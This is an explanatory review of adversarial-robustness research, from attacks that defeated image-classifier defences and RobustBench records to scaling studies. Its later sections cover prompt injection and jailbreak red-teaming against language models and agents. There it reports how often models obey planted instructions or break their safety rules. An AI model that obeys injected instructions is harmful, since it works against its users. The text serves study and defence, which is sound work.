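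The two defences that did not hide their gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network had 47% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of about 8/255, and the new attacks did not invalidate the claims made for it. The other network had 15% at about half that budget.

### Thirteen more defences

Testing then appeared to improve, as the share of new defences their designers tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them. For most of the thirteen, the attacks reduced the defended network's accuracy to that of a baseline model, so the defence had added no robustness.

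The attacks on these thirteen defences used techniques that were already well known. The designers had often tested their defences with an attack that had worked on an earlier one, without adapting it to their own. One of the thirteen defences keeps only the $k$ largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the picture alters which outputs are kept, so the network's scores change abruptly and the gradient is useless. But an attacker can still estimate a good direction by trying small changes and comparing the scores.

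Designers also often claimed that their defence worked better when combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. If a defence hides the gradient, the attack used in training can't reliably find adversarial examples, so the network doesn't learn to resist a stronger attack.

### The advantage of moving second

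Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does. In the min-max problem behind adversarial training, the attacker also moves second, choosing the perturbation after the defender has fixed the parameters. A designer who tests a defence against one existing attack is solving a much easier problem, because the defence only has to make that attack fail. Once the designer publishes the defence, other researchers can study it for as long as they like.

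This made published results very hard to compare. According to RobustBench, there are more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness, and it's still unclear which approaches work. Researchers now have a common test in AutoAttack and a common ranking in the RobustBench leaderboard. To keep out defences that only obstruct gradients, RobustBench excludes networks that use randomness or an optimisation loop when they classify a picture, among other restrictions. AutoAttack is still the standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity partly to its fixed settings, varied attacks and automatic convergence checks.

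A fixed test can't replace adaptive attacks, though, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate them. RobustBench therefore also accepts adaptive attack results and looks for the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

The defence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) shows how large the difference can be. Their network receives several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. They evaluated it with AutoAttack, including the version meant for defences that use randomness. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, then trained networks with the published code and built a stronger attack in stages. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the results were:

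| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, aimed at a copy that simply averages the layers' predictions | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps and runs and a different loss | 11.3% |

The test used only 100 pictures, so each figure could be off by several points, but a fall from 62% to 11% is far too large to be due to chance. The defence combines predictions by normalising them and taking the third-highest score for each class, and this had been hiding the gradient.

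The defence had also seemed credible because its perturbations resembled the class they were meant to produce. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a blank image and changed it to raise the network's score for "cat", cat-like shapes appeared, as they often do with robust networks. Zhang and colleagues showed that a network can produce such shapes and still have very little robustness.

The first version of the attack had an error that allowed perturbations up to ten times the permitted size. Fort found the error, and the figures in the table come from the corrected version.

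### One step of adversarial training

Adversarial training has survived this scrutiny because it doesn't depend on the attacker's failure. The usual recipe today, which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, took over from Wang and colleagues, repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 pictures, most of them generated by a diffusion model or a similar program. Run the network on them and keep its probabilities.
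2. Give each picture a random perturbation within the budget of eight brightness levels.
3. Run ten steps of PGD, each of which moves every value by two levels.
4. Run the network on both the clean and the attacked pictures, and calculate the training loss.
5. Update the weights by gradient descent.

A value that was 120 in the clean picture has to stay between 112 and 128. Ten steps of two levels can cross the whole range, so the attack can recover from a bad starting point.

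The loss in step 4 is the one used by TRADES, the method that balances clean and robust error:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term rewards the right answer on the clean picture. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the attack changes the network's probabilities $f$. Setting $\beta = 5$ gives stability considerable weight.

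Bartoldson and colleagues calculated the compute needed for a training step in forward passes, where one pass means running the network once on the batch. An ordinary step takes about three: one to get the answers and the equivalent of two to calculate the gradient for the weights. In adversarial training, each of the ten attack steps takes two passes and the clean probabilities take one more, which makes 21. The loss takes another two, and the gradient for the weights takes four because it involves both the clean and adversarial versions of every picture. The total is 27, nine times as many as in ordinary training.

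### The CIFAR-10 record

Mądry and colleagues' 47% was hard to beat without extra training images. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues trained a network partly on unlabelled images and reached 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack, according to RobustBench. Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% in 2023 with 50 million generated images, and Peng and colleagues raised this to 71.07% with a modified architecture. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a larger network on about 500 million images and reached 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%.

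Later that year, Amini and colleagues took a trained network of the same design and added MeanSparse, an operation that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. The modified network had 75.28% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy, and it leads VanillaBench, a July 2026 survey by Bunzel. But further attacks lowered its robust accuracy to 73.10%, so the network of Bartoldson and colleagues still holds the record for robustness against all known attacks, at 73.71%.

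The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. A later method from Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), described in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, comes close to the record. It adds random noise to each picture, smooths it repeatedly with a filter that preserves edges, and then classifies it with an adversarially trained network. Its accuracy was 90.12% on clean pictures, 74.32% under standard AutoAttack, and 73.00% under the version of AutoAttack that averages over randomness.

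| Year | Network | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | After attacks suited to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 47% (PGD) | – |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 59.53% | – |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 70.69% | – |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 71.07% | – |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | – |
| 2024 | Amini and colleagues | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 2026 | Stalder and colleagues | 74.32% | 73.00% |

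Robust accuracy rose by about 24 points from 2017 to 2023 and has risen by less than three points since. The best standard network classifies 99.5% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, about 26 points more than the best robust network does under attack.

The 2026 result is still useful because Stalder and colleagues used only about 35% of the computation used for the 2024 record. Their filter and noise helped smaller networks much more. The accuracy of a network with about 36 million parameters rose from 64.40% to 70.9% under the stricter attack. They suspect that the filter hides some of the gradient, and they built an attack that leaves out the noise and works around the filter. Some of the improvement remained under this attack.

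### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy, but seldom the accuracy that a similar network would have reached with standard training. Bunzel filled in the missing comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. They cover four tracks, each with its own data set and budget. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10 but sorts them into 100 classes. The gaps in this table are averages, in percentage points of clean accuracy:

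| Track | Models | Behind the best standard model | Behind a similar design | Behind the same design | Leading entry, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 93.6% / 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 95.51% / 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 75.13% / 44.78% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 78.80% / 62.12% |

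Comparing robust models with the best standard model exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust, because the best standard models have newer designs and some were trained on huge sets of extra images. On ImageNet, the average robust model is 17.9 points behind the best standard model but only 9.5 behind the median one. Comparing models of the same design is fairer, but for 94 of the 184 models that Bunzel could match, nobody had published the accuracy of exactly the same design with standard training, so he used a related one.

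One of these substitutions looks wrong. Bunzel puts the leading CIFAR-100 model 20.21 points below its substitute, which implies that the substitute is 95.34% accurate on CIFAR-100. He gives exactly the same figure for that substitute on CIFAR-10, and another common design in this family reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The 17.5-point gap is therefore probably too large. The 14.0-point gap from exact matches is more trustworthy, though it comes from only ten models.

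On ImageNet, Bunzel may instead have underestimated how much accuracy robust networks lose. Bunzel took the accuracy of standard networks from their original training recipes, although better recipes exist for the same designs. A robust network that benefited from modern training would then be compared with a standard network that did not.

The loss in clean accuracy that comes with robustness has shrunk over time. On CIFAR-10, the average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 87.14% in 2018 to 91.42% in 2024. On ImageNet, it rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024. The CIFAR-10 model that came closest to the best standard accuracy was 4.27 points below it and combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

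### What more computation would buy

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether the rest of the gap was simply a matter of scale. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million generated pictures. Then they fitted the loss with a formula that researchers had already used for language models:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

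Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, and $E$ is the loss that would remain however large they became. In their version, $B$ and $E$ also depend on how closely the generated pictures resemble real ones, and a closer resemblance lowers the final loss.

A formula like this can show how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more pictures. When the pictures are good, both should grow at about the same rate. By that standard, the record network of Wang and colleagues was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues confirmed this by using the same amount of computation to train a network of 79 million parameters, less than a third the size. It reached 71.59%, beating the older network. A network trained without any real photographs did about as well, at 71.7%.

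The long-range prediction is less encouraging, because the fitted curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90% even with unlimited computation and generated pictures as good as real ones. Reaching that level would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of 2024. The record run took a little over $10^{21}$, so the prediction assumes the curve holds for hundreds of millions of times more computation than the researchers tried.

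Such a long extrapolation is very uncertain. Stalder and colleagues fitted a straight line to earlier results, in which robust accuracy rises by about 4.2 points for every tenfold increase in computation. That line would reach 90% at about $10^{25}$ operations, a hundred thousand times fewer than Bartoldson and colleagues estimated. The true curve must bend, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, but we can't tell where from existing networks. Both estimates also assume that the training method stays the same.

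Results since 2024 fit the warning that progress through scale alone takes a lot of compute. Networks with the noise and filter gained less from longer training, about 3.3 points per tenfold increase, so their advantage shrinks. Stalder and colleagues suggest that large networks may learn something like the filter on their own.

### Pictures that no longer fit their labels

A limit of 90% would be strange if people could label all the attacked pictures correctly. To find out whether they can, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. The three people then labelled the clean originals.

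People labelled only about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, very close to the limit that the formula predicts. Some attacked pictures had become too unclear to identify. Others now looked like something else, such as a horse that people no longer recognised as one.

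The attack can't be responsible for all of the roughly 10% human error, because the three people also got more than a tenth of the clean originals wrong. The researchers used a stricter test to decide which pictures the attack had spoiled. They counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid, or about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer.

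Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. The network is about 17 points behind people either way, so invalid pictures explain why a perfect score is out of reach but not why the best networks still score in the 70s.

Three colleagues are a very small sample, and the match between their accuracy and the predicted limit could be a coincidence. Other work supports the basic finding, though. Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments by Gaziv and colleagues in which small changes to larger photographs also fooled people, more easily when the attacker had designed them to fool a robust network. That makes sense because a robust network ignores most faint, noise-like patterns, so the attacker has to alter what the picture shows. As networks become more robust, more of the successful attacks may be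 invalid.

The result weakens Goodfellow's main argument for norm limits, that any picture close enough to one labelled "cat" still shows a cat. With changes of up to 8/255 on tiny photographs, that is true of most pictures but not all. To reach 100% robust accuracy on this test, a network would have to keep labelling a picture "horse" even after the changes had made it look like a dog.

### A toy problem, still unsolved

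Many researchers doubt that defending against attacks within a small norm matters outside the laboratory. Goodfellow called such attacks a toy game, and Gilmer and colleagues complained in 2018 that most papers on defences studied these games without connecting them to any specific security concern. A real attacker can rotate a picture, cover part of it or choose a different one, and seldom needs the change to be invisible.

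Adversarial training offers little help against kinds of attack the network wasn't trained on. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), the attacker can change only 20 of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels, but can make them any colour. Under the strongest attacks, a network trained against small changes to every pixel kept less than 10% accuracy, while one trained against changes to a few pixels kept more than 30%. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* also lists this poor transfer among the method's main weaknesses, along with its cost for large models. Mathematical guarantees can't yet replace adversarial training, because they typically don't cover all the changes that a person would fail to notice.

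Defenders of the toy problem reply that it is the easiest version of adversarial robustness and is still unsolved. Bartoldson and colleagues worry that if a model that sorts tiny photographs into ten classes is this hard to protect, protecting much larger models may be impractical or even impossible. RobustBench gives other reasons to study small perturbations, including evidence that robust networks are easier to interpret and adapt better to new tasks.

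Higher robust accuracy against perturbations of 8/255 would do little to stop someone who can put a sticker on a road sign. But small perturbations are the right test of whether adversarial examples are innate to neural networks. Changing the training objective raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from zero to more than 70%, so fragility at this size is not inevitable for every network.

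## Do larger models become robust by themselves?

Larger models do not reliably become robust by themselves. Attackers need somewhat larger perturbations to fool today's more accurate image classifiers, but these perturbations are still tiny. Scale helps more against noise, masks and other changes not designed to fool the network. In language models, size helps consistently only with adversarial training, and without it helps on some tasks but not others.

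This counts against the idea that fragility comes only from weak models or scarce data. If that were true, fragility should fade as standard training is scaled up, even though the training objective doesn't account for an attacker.

### More accurate image classifiers

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones were generally easier to fool. Feng, Linsley and colleagues found the opposite in *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, a study presented at a 2025 workshop. They measured the smallest perturbation that changes a network's answer and found that it has grown as ImageNet accuracy has improved.

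That growth may not raise robust accuracy. Suppose the smallest perturbation that fools the network typically doubles from half a brightness level to one level. An attacker who may use eight levels will still fool the network on nearly every picture. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) describes two networks that both had 0% robust accuracy at 8/255, although one tolerated slightly larger perturbations than the other.

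Feng and colleagues also checked whether the perturbations altered the parts of a picture that people use to recognise the object. The perturbations matched those parts less well as networks became more accurate, so the networks' greater tolerance doesn't seem to come from seeing more as people do. Adversarial training improved both the tolerance and the match, as did harmonisation, which trains a network to rely on the same parts of a picture as people. Harmonised networks also kept their ImageNet accuracy, whereas *Adversarial alignment* (2023) had earlier found adversarially trained networks relatively inaccurate. Harmonisation's success supports the training claim, because the improvement came from a different objective and not from more scale.

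Overall resemblance to human vision is a poor guide to robustness, however. Hoak, Li and McDaniel, in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, ran AutoAttack on 144 ImageNet models and compared the results with the models' scores on 105 benchmarks. The table gives the share of the variation in robust accuracy that each average score explains:

| Average score | 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
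| Similarity to recordings from the visual cortex | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Similarity to human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy on ordinary and distorted pictures | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

The last row is the closest test of whether better vision makes models more robust. Accuracy explains about a fifth of the variation in robustness at a quarter of a brightness level and almost none at a full level, where none of the three relationships is statistically significant. However, the sample includes adversarially trained models, which tend to be robust but less accurate and could hide a positive trend among the other models.

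Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better. Models that classified objects by shape when shape and texture conflicted tended to be more robust, as did models whose responses to texture were more like those of the visual cortex. Hoak and colleagues also found that the robust models had similar patterns of scores across the benchmarks, while the fragile models had many different patterns. The researchers conclude that specific kinds of alignment lead to robustness. But the robust group may consist largely of adversarially trained models. If so, the training could have produced both the pattern of scores and the robustness.

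### Noise, masks and changes of style

Scale looks more useful against changes to a picture that are not worst-case. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. Their six types of attack included random colour shifts, geometric masks, common corruptions such as noise and blur, and artistic versions of objects. None of the attacks used gradients, and many of the changes were easy to see.

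They counted how often a change made a model misclassify a picture that it had got right. On average, ten times as much data lowered this rate by 3.2 percentage points, and ten times as many parameters lowered it by 13.4. But larger models usually train on more data, so each figure includes some of the other's effect. A joint fit gave

$$\text{success rate} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{pictures}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

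with the rate in per cent. By this formula, going from the smallest data set to the largest, about 18,000 times as many pictures, lowers the rate by only two points if the model stays the same size. With 36 models and two closely related quantities, the split between data and size is rough.

The best model, DINOv2-G, had a success rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million carefully selected pictures. Two SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many web pictures did nearly as well, and many CLIP models did worse than expected for the amount of data they were trained on. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute this to data quality. That is plausible, but the models also differ in design and training objective, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of data quality.

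People still did better than the models. Six volunteers sorted masked pictures into ten classes and averaged more than 93% accuracy even under the heaviest mask, while the best models managed about 87%. A ResNet-50 trained on masked pictures came close to human accuracy, but similar training did not protect networks against masks in new colours.

A model can improve on all these tests and still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, because a random change tests a typical direction, while an attacker looks for the worst one. In the two-spheres experiment, a network that made no errors on millions of random points still misclassified points close to typical ones. Photographs aren't spread out like points on a sphere, but random and worst-case changes differ for them too.

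When attackers do use gradients, size gives little protection. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) compared three DINOv2 networks, with 22, 86 and 304 million parameters, in a system for spotting defective products. The smallest did best on clean pictures, and its lead grew under PGD at 8/255. This is a reason not to assume that larger models are more robust, but the task is unusual and the system included a defence, so the result may not hold generally.

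Models that combine vision and language are much larger, but they can still be fooled, even by attacks made without access to them. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them on 200 pictures that other researchers had perturbed by up to 16/255 to fool different models. Accuracy fell from 63.5% to 27.0% for a Llama model with 90 billion parameters, and from 57.0% to 13.0% for a Qwen model with 72 billion. A much smaller model with extensive adversarial training scored 62.0% on both the clean and the perturbed pictures, though it had only 30 labels to choose from instead of 1,000.

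### From pixels to words

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token is one entry in a fixed list, so an attacker can't change it very slightly, as they can the brightness of a pixel. Text also has no agreed equivalent of the 8/255 limit used for images. The amount of text changed is a poor measure, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence and adding a paragraph of nonsense may leave it intact.

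The structure of the problem stays the same. The attacker holds the parameters fixed and looks for an input that raises the loss without changing the right answer. Gradients can still guide the search, although the attacker has to turn their direction into tokens. Defenders can train on the attacks they find.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), mostly from the research organisation FAR.AI, used this structure to study scale in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They took Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and newer Qwen2.5 models, and trained them as classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam and telling whether a film review was positive. The main attack added ten tokens to the end of a text, which rarely changes the correct label. The researchers counted only texts that a model had classified correctly before the attack, so mistakes it made without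 an attack did not count against its robustness.

Without adversarial training, the effect of size on robustness depended on the task. On film reviews, the attack succeeded nearly every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference when models compared the lengths of two words. Results for Qwen2.5 models were similarly mixed.

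*Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), an early account of the project, found that robustness depended heavily on chance. A different random seed or a slightly earlier pretraining checkpoint could change it more than doubling the model's size did, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. The paper suggests that training can reach many solutions that work equally well on clean text, only some of which are robust, and that model size has little influence on which one it reaches.

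That suggestion matters for the training claim because the models shared their data and had similar designs. On images, standard training on CIFAR-10 always leads to almost zero robust accuracy at 8/255, but on these language tasks it sometimes produced a fairly robust model by chance. This may be partly because an attacker has less freedom with ten extra tokens than with thousands of adjustable pixels. The evidence is incomplete, since the checkpoint comparison covered models only up to about a billion parameters and nobody repeated the pretraining from scratch.

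### Does attack or defence gain more from computation?

Adversarial training improved robustness much more consistently than increasing model size did. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation overall because each example took more to generate and train on.

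Larger models also stayed more robust when the attack changed. When Howe and colleagues moved the added tokens from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, the large models kept most of their robustness, while the small ones lost more. When the tokens came at the beginning, robustness did not transfer reliably at any size.

To compare the two sides, the researchers asked how much computation an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender spends more on adversarial training. For a model of fixed size, the relationship was roughly

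$$\text{attack computation} \propto (\text{defence computation})^{s}, \qquad s < 1$$

If $s$ were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much compute would force the attacker to use only twice as much. At every size tested, the attacker's compute therefore had to grow by a smaller factor than the defender's. But larger models started from a better position, and if that trend continues, attacking a big enough model could eventually take more compute than defending it. This is an extrapolation from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters and from one kind of defence.

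### More time to reason

A model can also use more computation when it answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer, and developers can let them write more. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, without adversarial training for the tasks involved. They contrast this approach with larger-scale pretraining, which they say has brought little or no robustness.

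On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic with misleading text inserted, more reasoning usually lowered the attack's success rate towards zero. It also helped against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. Forty human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to get a model to break its safety rules at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest. More reasoning helped little when an automated attacker rephrased harmful requests, partly because the attacker often found wordings that did not clearly break the rules.

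*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found similar results in 12 open models. One 32-billion-parameter model ignored about 35% of injected instructions when its reasoning was limited to 100 tokens, and about 75% when the limit was 16,000. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed as the limit rose.

The benefit reversed when they counted failures inside the reasoning itself. If each token carries a risk $p$ of revealing something it shouldn't, the risk over $L$ tokens is

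$$1-(1-p)^L$$

If each token carries a one in ten thousand risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. In one model, robustness to injected instructions measured this way fell from about 90% to below 20%. This drop matters more if an attacker can see the reasoning or if the model can take actions while it reasons.

Perturbed pictures remain harder to reason about. McDonald and colleagues point out that, in the experiments of Zaremba and colleagues, more reasoning reduced the success of such pictures against a version of o1 only from 46% to 39%. They propose that reasoning helps mainly when training has already made a model robust enough to interpret the attacked input. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy their models gained from reasoning step by step:

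| Model | Adversarial training | Gain on clean pictures | Gain on perturbed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 12.5 | 6.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA | Light | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | Extensive | 10.5 | 11.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision, 90B | None | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL, 72B | None | 10.5 | 5.0 |

The pattern fits their hypothesis, but the test had only 200 pictures, so the difference between 6.5 and 9.5 points is only six pictures. A white-box test gave a clearer difference. The researchers repeated a defensive instruction five times in the prompt and counted the PGD steps needed for a successful attack at a very large budget, 64/255. The number rose from about 25 to 63 for the most robust model, but only from 6 to 7 for ordinary LLaVA. Extra computation therefore seems to supplement adversarial training more than replace it.

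### Newer models acting as agents

Tests of deployed systems can't settle why standard training produces fragile networks. Developers give these models many kinds of safety training, so a newer model differs from an older one in much more than scale. Prompt injection also causes a different kind of error from mislabelling a slightly altered picture. The model may interpret the planted instruction correctly and err only in following it.

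Skill at following instructions can make a model more likely to follow ones it should ignore. In *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026), larger Qwen3 models were worse than smaller ones at ignoring distracting instructions when they answered without reasoning. Reasoning made the small and medium-sized standard models even worse, and helped only the mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

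Other tests from 2026 found more benefit from capability. *CAVEAT* (2026) measured how often shopping agents made the best purchase in a setting that steered them away from it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol chose the best purchase 51.7% of the time with little reasoning and 90.0% with a lot. The older GPT-5.5 rose from 11.7% to 50.0% with moderate reasoning, then stopped improving. In *AgentPerturb* (2026), the three most capable of ten models lost less than half as much performance under disturbances as the others did on average. The overall link with capability was still weak and not statistically significant, and the models' rankings on the two benchmarks were almost unrelated.

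Newer or larger models did not always resist injected instructions better. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4, and 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. In an earlier public competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), GPT-4.5 was not much more robust than GPT-4o, despite being about ten times larger. The UK AI Security Institute also observed that more capable models don't necessarily have better safeguards, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

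*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a later public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. A model's family and training method predicted its robustness better than its general capability did. Attacks that beat the most robust models also worked on many of the others, with success rates of 44% to 81%, but attacks that beat less robust models seldom worked on more robust ones.
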